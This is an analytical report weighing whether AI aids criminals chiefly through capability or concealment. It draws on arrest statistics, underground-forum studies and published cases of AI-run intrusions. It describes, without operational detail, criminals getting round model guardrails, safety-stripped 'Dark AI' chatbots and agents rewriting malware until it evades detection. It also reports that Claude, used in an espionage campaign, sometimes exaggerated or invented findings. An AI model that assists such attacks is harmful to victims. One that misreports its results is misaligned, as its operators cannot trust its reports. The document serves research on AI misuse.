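The estimated total was between 871 and 927 arrests, though the listed figures add up to between 881 and 937. Either way, there were about three arrests per 1,000 complaints. Allowing for the five in six victims who do not report lowers the rate to perhaps 0.05%. For comparison, American police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in 2016.

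The estimate could overstate or understate the risk. An arrest may not lead to a conviction, so the chance of punishment was lower than the chance of arrest. But many of the complaints were about fraud, while most of the counted arrests were for hacking. Arrests for online fraud would be missing from the total if police recorded the offence simply as fraud. The paper's 0.3% is still close to the British charge rates, which are based on different data.

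If those rates are roughly right, the average online offender had little risk of capture for AI to remove, which favours the capability view. Even at the British fraud rate of 0.45%, and with the generous $500,000 penalty, perfect concealment would be worth $2,250 per attempt, less than half the value of doubling the example offender's success.

### Why the average can mislead

Some offenders may face a serious risk even when the average risk is low. After the national bureau's screening, forces in England and Wales received only about 4% as many fraud referrals as there were recorded frauds. But 13% of the fraud cases that forces closed ended in a charge or summons. The closed cases are not the same ones as that year's referrals, so this figure is only a rough guide to the risk once a force takes up a case. At a 13% risk, perfect concealment in the invented example would be worth $65,000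 per attempt, far more than doubling the success rate.

AI could help such an offender just by preventing a viable lead from appearing, so that his fraud joined the roughly 96% that no force investigates. Someone who uses his own bank account in the same country as his victims would gain a lot from this, but a gang would gain almost nothing if the bureau already screens out reports about it.

Forces closed 68% of computer misuse cases because they had identified no suspect, compared with 29% of fraud cases. Only 1.3% of the computer misuse cases ended in a charge. Police often can't identify a suspect even when the bureau thinks there is a lead worth following, so most hackers whose crimes reach British police already have much of the protection that AI might offer. Police also closed 69.4% of theft cases in the year to March 2026 because they had identified no suspect, and shoplifters and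 bicycle thieves have little need for AI to stay anonymous.

The risk also depends on the size of the crime. In the FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace, NIBRS 2024* (2026), which covers incidents recorded by American police, the average amount stolen online was $19,257, but the median was about $368. Federal courts mostly deal with much larger cases. The median loss in the Sentencing Commission's cases was $239,730, and only 7% involved $6,500 or less.

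A thief who takes $368 at a time would lose money if he faced the example's $1,500 expected cost of punishment. People keep stealing such sums, which suggests that they face a lower risk or a lighter penalty, or that they don't weigh the risk as the model assumes. So the average rate probably overstates the value of concealment for small thefts, though it probably understates that value for someone planning to take a quarter of a million dollars from an American company.

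### Whether the chance of capture changes behaviour

The model assumes that people offend less when punishment becomes more likely. Becker noted that nearly all theories of crime agree on this, though he left open whether the effect is large or negligible. He also reported that judges commonly believed the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. Two studies from the 1960s supported the judges' view by comparing American states on seven serious crimes, including burglary, robbery and car theft. Crime was lower where punishment was more likely and where it was heavier, and probability usually had the larger effect. A 10% rise in either the probability or the severity of punishment generally went with a fall in crime of less than 10%.

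A crime wave can overwhelm the police and lower the chance of punishment, so part of the correlation in comparisons between states may run from crime to enforcement. Later researchers looked for changes in policing that did not simply follow changes in crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed their work in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He noted that almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, with much less on the chance of conviction afterwards.

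That finding supports the concealment view, because catching someone usually depends on linking them to the crime, which concealment is meant to prevent. But the research is mostly about street crime, where more police on a corner visibly raise the risk of being caught. It doesn't show how people respond when that risk falls from 0.3% to 0.1%, and they may not notice the difference.

Becker also concluded that if a 10% higher chance of punishment deters more crime than a 10% heavier penalty, offenders must on balance like taking risks, at least within the range of punishments they face. A cautious person would pay more than *pF* to be rid of the risk, as people do when they pay more for insurance than their expected losses, but someone who likes risk would pay less. So if Becker was right about offenders, *pF* overstates what most of them would pay for a disguise.

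Evidence from online crime is thinner, but the market for "booter" services has given researchers a good test. Customers pay these services to flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. In the 2019 study *Booting the Booters*, Ben Collier and colleagues used five years of attack measurements and a time-series model to see whether attacks fell after police intervened.

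Closing individual booter services reduced attacks significantly, but only briefly. The biggest FBI operation, in December 2018, combined arrests with the seizure of many booter websites and cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain all of that fall, because customers also had fewer services to buy from. Highly publicised court cases come closer to testing fear alone, because they drew attention to punishment without removing much of the supply, and they had no consistent effect on attacks.

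A campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency suggests that a targeted warning can do better. For about six months from December 2017, the agency bought search adverts telling people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. UK attacks stopped growing during the campaign, while US attacks kept rising. The comparison covers only two countries, which may have differed in other ways. The customers were also often young gamers, who may be easier to scare than professional fraudsters.

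National trends offer no obvious evidence of deterrence, though they can't rule it out. The ONS estimates that computer misuse against individuals fell by 54% between the year to March 2017 and the year to June 2026. A charge rate of about one in a thousand recorded offences seems unlikely to explain that fall. Fraud, as estimated by survey, rose by 34% over the same period.

### The risk that offenders believe in

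The strongest objection to these calculations is that offenders don't know the real value of *p* and act on what they believe it to be. Suppose the person in the first example thinks he has a 5% chance of punishment. He expects to lose $22,000 on each attempt, so he stays honest. If he then comes to believe that an AI tool makes him untraceable, he will expect to gain $3,000 and may go ahead, even if the tool doesn't work. His actual risk was only 0.3%, so the fraud would have been profitable on average without the tool.

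AI could therefore encourage crime by making people feel anonymous, even if investigators trace them as easily as before. Worry about a provider's logs could instead deter them. An offender who already feels completely safe gains no confidence from a disguise, whatever his real risk. These beliefs affect how many people offend, but not what share of them the police can trace. Arrest counts won't show how many people were encouraged or deterred, and surveys of offenders' confidence won't show how many can be traced.

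It is hard to find out what offenders believe about their risk. Eoyang and colleagues wrote that it was safe to assume that the people behind a major ransomware campaign, who locked victims' files and demanded payment, believed they would never be caught. They inferred this from low arrest rates, not from evidence of what anyone believed.

Offenders' willingness to write about their crimes is a better, though still indirect, indication of the risk of capture. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort about 121,000 thread-opening posts from the forum Nulled, made between January 2015 and May 2016, by whether they disclosed a crime. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 83% of the 100 posts they had labelled by hand.

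A quarter of the opening posts contained explicitly criminal material, such as offers of stolen accounts. Roughly a third of the people who started threads disclosed a crime at least once. The rest posted only harmless or ambiguous material, and it is impossible to tell from the posts alone whether each of them was hiding crimes from the police or had none to hide. Those who disclosed crimes either thought their pseudonyms would protect them or did not much care. The forum's database later leaked, including its private messages, and two of the study's six authors work for the Dutch police.

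## What offenders say they use AI for

Offenders who write about their crimes online also discuss their tools, which since late 2022 have often included AI. Three research teams have recently studied these conversations. The uses they recorded give some idea of whether offenders want AI for skill or for concealment, though none of the teams set out to answer that question.

### Mostly ordinary work

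Hughes and colleagues had the most material on AI. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". This gave them 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers read about 3,200 of these closely, choosing some at random, some by topic and some with a language model. The model mostly picked out long discussions of coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues write that its choices alone would have been "wholly misleading", because other uses were far more common.

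Forum members who used AI for programming mostly wanted help with routine tasks, such as fixing an error or writing a short script, and the script was often for a lawful day job or a hobby. AI saved time for people who could already code, but beginners could not spot the mistakes in its output and were usually better off with the ready-made criminal tools that circulate on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw.

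AI was more useful in old schemes that earn many small sums. Members used it to fill websites with articles for advertising revenue, assemble e-books and run romance scams. One member who sold intimate content under an invented face described replying to customers in a cloned voice and making live deepfake video calls to the most doubtful. The seller said they used the voice because it helped gain customers' trust, which makes it capability uplift.

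Guardrails are safety rules that make a model refuse harmful requests. After late 2024, members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and effort to hold back large-scale use by novices, even though determined offenders get past them.

The August 2026 version of the study extends the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and adds 575 threads that the team read closely. The biggest change was that many forum members took up Anthropic's model Claude, again mainly for the general coding that an illegal business needs. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Others announced finished software and then found that nobody would pay for it.

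A smaller study had similar findings. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) searched for forum threads from January to July 2025, using tools from Flare Systems, a security company where one of them works. The search returned 12,707 threads, and they kept the 163 that dealt with criminal uses of AI and fell within their scope. These contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums, ranging from beginners' sites to communities that vet their members.

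Some contributors proposed new uses for AI, including chatbots for rehearsing a scam, synthetic voices with local accents for scam call centres, and agents that would bargain with ransomware victims. All of these would help to carry out a crime. Others suggested using AI to vary spam so that it got past filters. Dupont and colleagues judged that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. The contributors' complaints about bad code concern models that are now well over a year old, so they are weak evidence of what today's models can do for a criminal.

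### Hiding from platforms

The pattern-hiding that Hughes and colleagues count among AI's successes is mostly meant to fool online platforms. Social networks and search engines look for signs that software is running an account or a website, such as repeated wording or unnaturally regular activity. Spammers and fraudsters were disguising those signs long before chatbots, and AI helps them vary text and behaviour as a person would.

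A platform that spots a fake account will usually close it, and the owner loses the income from it even if nobody tries to find out who he is. He would want to keep his accounts open even if he could never go to prison, so most of the benefit of AI here is in making him more capable rather than harder to trace.

The same reasoning applies to requests to remove the watermarks that mainstream AI models add to images, one of two kinds of request that became more common in 2026. A fake profile picture works better without a mark showing that AI made it. Removing the mark does little to hide the person who requested the image, because a basic watermark doesn't name them.

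The other was for ways around the device checks that technology companies use to stop one person from running many accounts. Members increasingly discussed phone farms (large sets of handsets controlled by one operator) and residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections). Neither is an AI tool, but Hughes and colleagues think AI has made phone farms more popular, probably because an operator who can generate endless content needs more accounts to post it from. If so, AI has increased demand for an older way of avoiding detection without providing a new one.

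Some forum members discussed using AI to get past identity checks on large social sites when they set up fake accounts for romance fraud. A false identity makes the persona believable and also keeps the offender's name out of the site's records. The posts don't show which benefit mattered more to them. Talk of deepfakes in frauds against businesses was mostly speculation or discussion of news reports.

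### Where fraudsters mention AI

Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted mentions of AI on Dread, a large forum reached through the anonymity network Tor. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related terms, including the names of chatbots, "deepfake" and "voice cloning". They found 1,102 posts and comments with at least one of these terms, all but 83 of them from after the release of ChatGPT.

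| Stage | What its communities discuss | Mentions of AI | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake and forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community produced 62% of the mentions of AI, while the communities concerned with false identities and laundering, where concealment matters most, together produced 3%. At first sight, this seems to count heavily against the view that AI helps criminals mainly by making them harder to trace. Sundriyal and colleagues write that 86% of AI discussion took place in the first three stages, but the figures in their table add up to 97%.

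The comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers applied the label "capability" to a single community, called "hacking", regardless of why its members were interested in AI. A member who asked there how to disguise who had written a piece of malware would have added to the capability total. Deepfakes were also discussed outside the communities for forgers. The word "deepfake" appeared in 218 posts and comments across the nine communities, and at least 188 of those were outside the identity stage.

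The researchers also left out Dread's community for operational security, the offenders' term for precautions against being caught. This was sensible because the community attracts users from the whole forum and would have made a study of fraud less focused, but it is also the obvious place to look for people who want AI to help them hide. The researchers also excluded the channels of specific marketplaces, where a customer who buys a forged licence may not know or care whether AI made it.

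The size of the communities also matters. When AI mentions are measured as a share of content, identity forgery ranks second, just ahead of fraud technique. The difference is negligible, since at the fraud technique rate the forgery communities would have produced about 28 mentions instead of 30. But the similar rates suggest that forgers talk about AI about as often as other fraudsters do, which can't be seen from the raw count of 30.

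The laundering community mentioned AI only five times in more than 11,000 posts and comments. Its size doesn't explain the low figure, because at the technique stage's rate it would have mentioned AI about 19 times. The first mention came in February 2025, over two years after ChatGPT's release. Detectives reached the romance fraudster Fredrick Diji by following the money, so an offender who wanted AI to make them harder to trace would have good reason to use it for laundering. That launderers so rarely mention AI is the best evidence in the study against the concealment view.

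A word count can't distinguish using AI from gossip about it, so this evidence is not conclusive. Sundriyal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether AI has little to offer at the later stages, hasn't reached them yet, or doesn't come up when working fraudsters talk in a semi-public place.

### Prompts as evidence

When offenders connect AI with being traced, they often see AI as a danger. Dupont and colleagues sorted their material into themes, and concerns about AI made up 17.6% of it. Half of those concerns were doubts about whether AI was any good. Worries about operational security made up 3.2% of the material, probably about eight threads, since the 24.4% on misuse of legal AI products was 61 threads.

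The experienced users who raised these worries knew that AI companies can monitor what customers type, and they expected their prompts to leave a record, whether or not police often obtain such records. They agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively cooperate with the police. One contributor to XSS, a forum for skilled cybercriminals, told the others to treat every new chat as a summons to an investigator's office. Another warned that Tor protects people less than they think if they sign in to the same AI account each time.

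They were no more trusting of AI services made for criminals. Some thought these might be traps, and one suspected that the seller of a scam-calling tool could secretly receive every password it collected. The second fear is of other criminals, whom an offender may also want to hide from.

Such services have promised concealment. In an advert that Hughes and colleagues date to early 2023, the seller of one "Dark AI", a chatbot with its safety rules removed, claimed that "anyone can carry out illegal activities without being traced". The seller also promised that it would reply quickly and discuss anything illegal, so the advert doesn't show which feature buyers cared about. Few buyers seem to have got much use from these products. In 2024, the apparent developers of another Dark AI admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anybody could get the same results without it.

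An offender worried about logs can run an open-weight model on his own computer. Dupont and colleagues found that forum members liked local models because they offered privacy and had fewer restrictions. Only the privacy counts as concealment uplift, since fewer restrictions would help a criminal even if nobody were looking for him. But members also thought local models were much weaker. One user of the XSS forum claimed that a home computer would never deliver even 1% of the speed, power and depth of a commercial model.

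These offenders therefore had to choose between power and privacy, and they talked more about powerful models than private ones. Of the 61 threads about legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 mentioned DeepSeek, whose models people can run offline, and 12 mentioned Claude. But mentions are a poor measure of use, partly because ChatGPT is so well known. Open-weight models have improved since mid-2025, so offenders may now give up less performance for privacy. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that in April 2026 a forum member promoted a free hacking assistant that runs entirely on the user's machine.

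Stolen AI accounts can also keep a buyer's own name out of a provider's records, but buyers may mainly want the lower price. In June 2025, a seller on the forum Exploit.in offered Google accounts for $80 each, with an AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. Buyers who mainly wanted an account in someone else's name might be willing to pay more than the official price, so the two-thirds discount suggests that they wanted cheap AI. The seller may also have lowered the price because Google might shut the accounts. In 2026, Sophos found another seller advertising shared access to several models as cost-effective.

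Police could make use of offenders' fear of logs. Dupont and colleagues suggest planting stories on forums about criminals exposed by their use of AI, so that others hesitate to adopt it. This might slow the spread of AI among offenders without reducing crime much, because a fraudster who is afraid of chatbots can go back to his old scripts.

### Concealment for sale without AI

Offenders show limited interest in AI as a disguise, possibly because they already have other ways to avoid being traced. Ricaldi, Kyurkchiev and Pekaric (2026), in *A Bulletproof Business?*, studied adverts for the basic services that cybercrime relies on, such as web hosting and bulk email. They trained a simple text classifier on 261 hand-labelled messages and applied it to 1,116,071 Telegram messages sent in 167 criminal communities between January 2023 and March 2025.

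The classifier marked 18.57% of the messages as adverts for such services. Of these adverts, 37.66% claimed that the service was "bulletproof", meaning that it would withstand complaints, takedowns or police action. When checked by hand, about 77% of the messages marked as bulletproof actually made that claim. A single community posted half of all the adverts, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of its sellers.

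Bulletproof hosting keeps a phishing site online, which a criminal would want even if he could never be arrested, and it may also keep his details from the police. Virtual private networks and proxies are more purely for concealment. They made up only 0.36% and 0.66% of all messages. But adverts for virtual private networks appeared in 83 of the communities, more than for any other service, so they reached a wide range of criminals even though few sellers repeated them often.

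Ricaldi and colleagues counted adverts, not sales, and a seller's claim to be bulletproof may be false. The adverts still show that sellers expect customers to care about staying out of reach, and that sellers were offering this without AI. Very little of the forum talk is about AI hiding an offender better than these services do.

### What open forums leave out

Forum talk probably understates AI's help with concealment more than its help with carrying out crimes. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had greatly helped criminals, people would have appeared on the forums to profit by selling it or writing guides, as they did with earlier tools. That is reasonable for a tool that works just as well when thousands of people have it, but a method of hiding often loses its value once investigators, who also read the forums, learn of it. Dupont and colleagues note that members may keep their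 best knowledge to themselves, partly to avoid police attention, and that an unknown number of the posts they studied came from security analysts posing as criminals.

Records of what hackers actually did with AI are rarer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, of prompt histories that hackers accidentally left exposed online. The hackers used AI to write software and malware and to look for flaws in other people's systems. One hacker, who Cisco thought was a developer of modest skill, used AI to build a tool that scanned 9,180 machines and collected passwords and source code from 54 systems.

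These records support the capability view more strongly than the forums do. Skilled hackers were using AI to automate the search for unknown software flaws, whereas Hughes and colleagues had found no credible sign of this on the forums. Novices, as on the forums, struggled to get beyond building their tools. Most of the hackers also relied on closed models, despite the logs their providers keep. But Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their own chat histories. Hackers who choose a model for its privacy are less likely to make that mistake, so the sample leaves out many of those who care most about concealment.

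Organised fraud groups and state hackers are largely missing from this evidence. CrimeBB, for instance, covers only forums that anyone can join, and a fraud company with its own staff or an intelligence service has little need to ask there how to use a chatbot. If such groups use AI to hide, evidence of it is more likely to appear in the systems they attack and in the records of any AI company whose models they use.

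## Computer intrusions run with AI, and who was identified

An intrusion leaves evidence in several places. Victims keep records of network traffic, security companies collect malware, and an AI provider may hold the instructions that the attackers typed. Since 2025, investigators have used such evidence to publish accounts of several intrusions in which AI did much of the work.

### How investigators trace an intrusion

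A Chinese operation that people built without AI agents shows the usual methods. In August 2026, the US government seized the domains behind QScan, which searched the internet for vulnerable machines, and QTRouter, which hid where attacks came from. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, the NSA and the CNMF, a US military cyber unit, attributed both systems to a group called QTFY, and QTFY to a company named Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

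Servers and domains are often the first clues. Investigators try to find out who rented a server, which email account registered a domain and which other machines connected to it. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* describes how investigators traced the internet addresses used in a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email addresses in China. One Gmail address contained the group's name and had been receiving complaints from victims, including one from a healthcare organisation in August 2020 that said, "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong." Both systems also had fixed domains written into their code and could not run without them, so seizing the domains shut them down.

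In *The infrastructure quartermaster*, the network company Lumen reported logins to QTRouter's control panel from internet addresses assigned to the city of Nanjing. It warned that an address alone cannot show where an operator is, and concluded only that the group might come from Nanjing. The US agencies also listed the hacking company's dealings with two units of China's Ministry of State Security and found former Chinese soldiers among its hackers.

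Because programmers reuse code, analysts also compare new malware with old samples. They note what language the intruders write in and when they are active. Payments for ransoms and servers leave a trail, and an informant or arrested accomplice can supply a name.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal, suspected of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, who exposed a server's address and several access tokens by mistake. The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a domain that imitated the French national police.

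Any of these clues can mislead, because an intruder can rent a server under a false name, hijack someone else's server or copy another group's code. Attribution is more convincing when different kinds of evidence agree, as the internet addresses, email account and business contracts did for QTFY.

### Which clues AI weakens

AI can disguise clues from a person's habits. A model can write a fluent English ransom note for someone who speaks little English, but that person still has to instruct the model, and the instructions may reveal what language they speak. In 2025, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a simulated version of the criminal's standing instructions to the agent, with a request for replies in Russian.

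Language also provided a clue when AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. The Israeli security company Dream found the attackers' working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, and the analysis of the targets was in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* adds that the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, but that would be true whoever stole it. Only the status reports hint at who the operator was, and the evidence is weak because a model can write in either script on request.

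Malware has become easier to disguise. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if it was detected, rewrote it until it wasn't. This mainly keeps the malware working, but each rewrite may also remove features that analysts use to link attacks.

Investigators can learn less from the hours of an attack when AI agents can work at any time. In another espionage operation, based in the Chinese city of Changsha, thirteen AI agents collected material on a schedule, and some of the group's systems kept running while their owners were away.

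AI also makes an attacker's skill a poor guide to who they are. Investigators could once assume that a long, complex campaign needed a well-funded team. Anthropic no longer considers that assumption reliable, partly because a lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 political and related organisations in 2026 and broke into at least 14. An investigator who attributed that campaign to a government would look for the wrong people. This is probably the best support for the concealment view in these cases, though Anthropic gives no example of an investigator making that mistake.

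AI does much less to hide money, infrastructure and motive. The 2025 extortionist demanded payment in Bitcoin, and an AI agent doesn't remove the need to receive and spend the money. Agents can register domains and set up servers, as the Russian-speaking group's did, but somebody still has to control them.

In a propaganda operation described in the same Anthropic report, the operators used Claude to write and rewrite articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 fake news sites with different political slants. Although the text was disguised, all the sites ran on the same infrastructure, so investigators could connect them and trace them to a French advertising agency. The investigators couldn't confirm which clients had paid for the work.

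The Russian-speaking group rewrote its malware, but its choice of whom to spy on still helped to identify it. It targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers and stole designs from drone manufacturers. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known group of Russian state hackers, because its methods and targets matched earlier public reports.

Criminals also steal access to AI models. Businesses connect their software to a hosted model with an API key, a code that charges the usage to their account. An intruder with a stolen key looks to the provider like the real customer. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one for about three weeks. Anthropic says stolen keys give criminals cover, as well as free computing and something to resell.

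Using a stolen key, like running a model privately, only removes a risk that using AI created. Anthropic noticed the activity in both of these cases anyway.

### What AI added

The table compares seven operations. The third column gives the most specific identification in the published accounts, which may be less than investigators know.

| Operation | AI's part | Who was identified | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
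| Extortion of 17 or more organisations, 2025 | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data, wrote ransom notes | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | 80–90% of the tactical work | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic |
| Espionage from Changsha, reported in 2026 | Scouted targets, searched for software flaws | Two university students, not named | Anthropic |
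| Espionage centred on Ukraine, reported in 2026 | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | A known Russian group and one operator's alias | Anthropic |
| Intrusion into Taiwanese government systems, July 2026 | Up to eight agents ran most of the attack | Nobody | Taiwan's monitors and Dream |
| Attacks assisted by DeepSeek, reported in August 2026 | Scouted targets, wrote malware | Chinese state-affiliated groups | TeamT5 |
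| QScan and QTRouter, 2018–2026 | None reported | A company and several of its clients | FBI and Lumen |

In the six cases that involved AI, most of the reported help was with labour. The 2025 extortionist had Claude read the victims' financial records and work out how much each could pay. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and the notes quoted the victims' own figures. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could have the impact of a criminal team.

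The operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 divided the work between themselves and Claude more formally. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an example in which Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a network, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

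Human supervision has decreased since then. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, November 2026) describes a study by the security company Check Point of an attack tool called ARTEX. In one campaign, the attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup, and ARTEX's agents produced over 400,000 messages while working on 292 targets, though they too made mistakes.

Some attackers also used AI to find flaws that nobody had reported. The Changsha group's agents examined the software of network devices and found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. The French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites.

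Some of this scale is not new, however. On one day in 2024, QScan processed over two million automated scanning and testing tasks, using more than 200 ready-made attacks. The gain from AI should therefore be compared with that kind of automation rather than with a person typing commands. AI mainly adds the ability to adapt to each network, and Anthropic found that criminals often relied on the model to handle the details of unfamiliar systems.

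*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, but these users had the highest average risk scores. The share of users rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of that rise.

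"Defence evasion" was the largest category of activity, and 84.4% of the accounts had used Claude for it. The most common forms were disguising malicious files and disabling security tools, which keep an attack going whether or not anyone is looking for the attacker, so this result favours the concealment view less than it seems to. Some users also wanted to defeat browser fingerprinting, which lets websites recognise a returning device. This could help hide a person, but it also helps people run many fake accounts.

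Anthropic's reports are better suited to finding whether AI makes criminals more capable than whether it makes them harder to trace. The company defines uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and judges it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. By those measures, a model that halved a hacker's risk of arrest but changed nothing else would provide no uplift.

### How far investigators got

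Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group in a report that November. Kwok uses the campaign to show how little people now need to do, and warns that agents hide their tracks too well for humans to identify who is responsible. But Anthropic attributed this attack despite the attackers' heavy use of AI. It did not publish the evidence for its attribution, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

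In the Changsha operation, Anthropic came closer to identifying individuals, finding that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic does not explain how it learned this, but the style of their malware would not have revealed such personal details.

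It is less clear whom the students were working for. Their automated systems scouted foreign governments and collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but all the victims of the intrusions they carried out by hand were in China.

In the Taiwanese case, the government may know who was responsible, but the public doesn't. The attackers' agents mapped 21 connected systems over about four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry said it had determined the source of the attack, but Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* notes that the ministry did not disclose it. The ministry's statement did not mention China, according to Al-Monitor's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month* (2026).

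Lee reports that Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used. If investigators had known the model, they might have known which company, if any, to ask for records, though the model's name would not have identified the attackers.

Working with agents also creates evidence that a human intruder might never write down. Agents need notes to keep track of a long task, and in the 2025 espionage campaign Claude documented every stage so that another operator could take over. In the Taiwanese case, Dream recovered about 1,400 files and used them to reconstruct twelve waves of attacks. Check Point used criminals' own ARTEX setups to learn the attackers' goals, which models they chose and each step their agents took.

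The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations with an AI agent to follow a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Using technical traces in a separate report on the attacks, it confirmed that both accounts described the same group. Such files can show exactly what an intruder did but not necessarily who the intruder is, and Trend Micro calls the group by a code name.

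The chief analyst of TeamT5, the Taiwanese firm whose findings Lee cites, called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails", which is a reason to choose it even for someone with no fear of being traced. TeamT5 still recognised the groups using DeepSeek as state-affiliated. It also measured the rise in their attacks, so it must have been able to follow them before and after they adopted AI. This is some evidence that AI had not erased the features TeamT5 used to identify them.

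QTFY's operators hid well without AI. They sent their traffic through commercial proxy services and hijacked household devices, so that an attack could seem to come from another country or from the victim's own area. Their known attacks on American targets began in 2018, eight years before the seizure. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, estimates that two similar Chinese networks ran for years before the US government disrupted them, one for about two years and the other for four and a half.

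Those periods show that attackers could already buy or build strong concealment, and none of the AI cases clearly shows a large improvement on it. The periods don't show how long the operators went unidentified, because governments may know for years who runs a network before they act or publish. Attackers could also use AI agents to carry out an intrusion and a relay network to hide it.

Attackers who live abroad often avoid arrest even after they are named. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* describes defendants whom prosecutors named and charged but who remained at large. By contrast, Uren reports that Australian police arrested two suspected members of the hacking group TeamPCP near Perth in September 2026, after a series of attacks on widely used software earlier that year. Uren doesn't connect the group's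 attacks with AI.

### The cases nobody saw

A case is published only if someone notices the intrusion and someone learns that AI was involved. The victim's own records may contain no trace of the model or the instructions given to it, so learning of the AI's involvement often depends on a provider monitoring its users or on attackers leaving their files exposed. Four of the six AI cases in the table came from one provider, Anthropic, which acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

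A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the published identification rate. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 intrusions with AI, half using a hosted model and half using models they run themselves. The provider notices 10% of the intrusions that use its hosted model, and leaked files reveal 1% of the others. That makes 55 published cases, 50 of which involve the hosted model. If investigators identify the attackers in 20 of those 50 cases and in none of the other five, the identification rate is 36% among published cases but only 2% among all 1,000 intrusions.

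Published cases therefore probably overstate how often investigators identify attackers who use AI. They could also understate it, because Taiwan's ministry did not publish its conclusion and Anthropic gives authorities information that it doesn't publish. Intrusions without AI also go unnoticed. None of these reports includes a fair test, which would start from a random sample of victims, establish which attackers had used AI, and compare how often investigators identified those who had and those who hadn't.

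The same filters affect the evidence on capability. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. Unsuccessful or trivial uses of AI are less likely to appear in either source. Anthropic and security companies such as Dream and Check Point also have a commercial interest in showing that they can find serious threats. Selection distorts the capability evidence less than the evidence on tracing, because a single well-documented intrusion can show that agents are able to do the work of a team, but not how often attackers get away.

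Mousicos reports that attackers increasingly use Chinese models and that these are often cheaper to run, so Anthropic's cases are also likely to become less representative.

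## Synthetic identities and deepfakes in fraud

A fraudster may need a false identity to win the victim's trust and to receive the money in an account under another name. AI can help with both by imitating a real person or by generating a face and identity documents for an invented one.

### Invented people and stolen ones

When a thief borrows money in a real person's name, that person gets the debt collector's letters or sees an unfamiliar loan on their credit record, and tells the bank they never applied. A synthetic identity matches no real person, so there is no one to alert the bank. The lender loses the money but sees only a customer who has stopped paying. If it writes the loan off as an ordinary bad debt, the crime goes undetected and no investigation begins.

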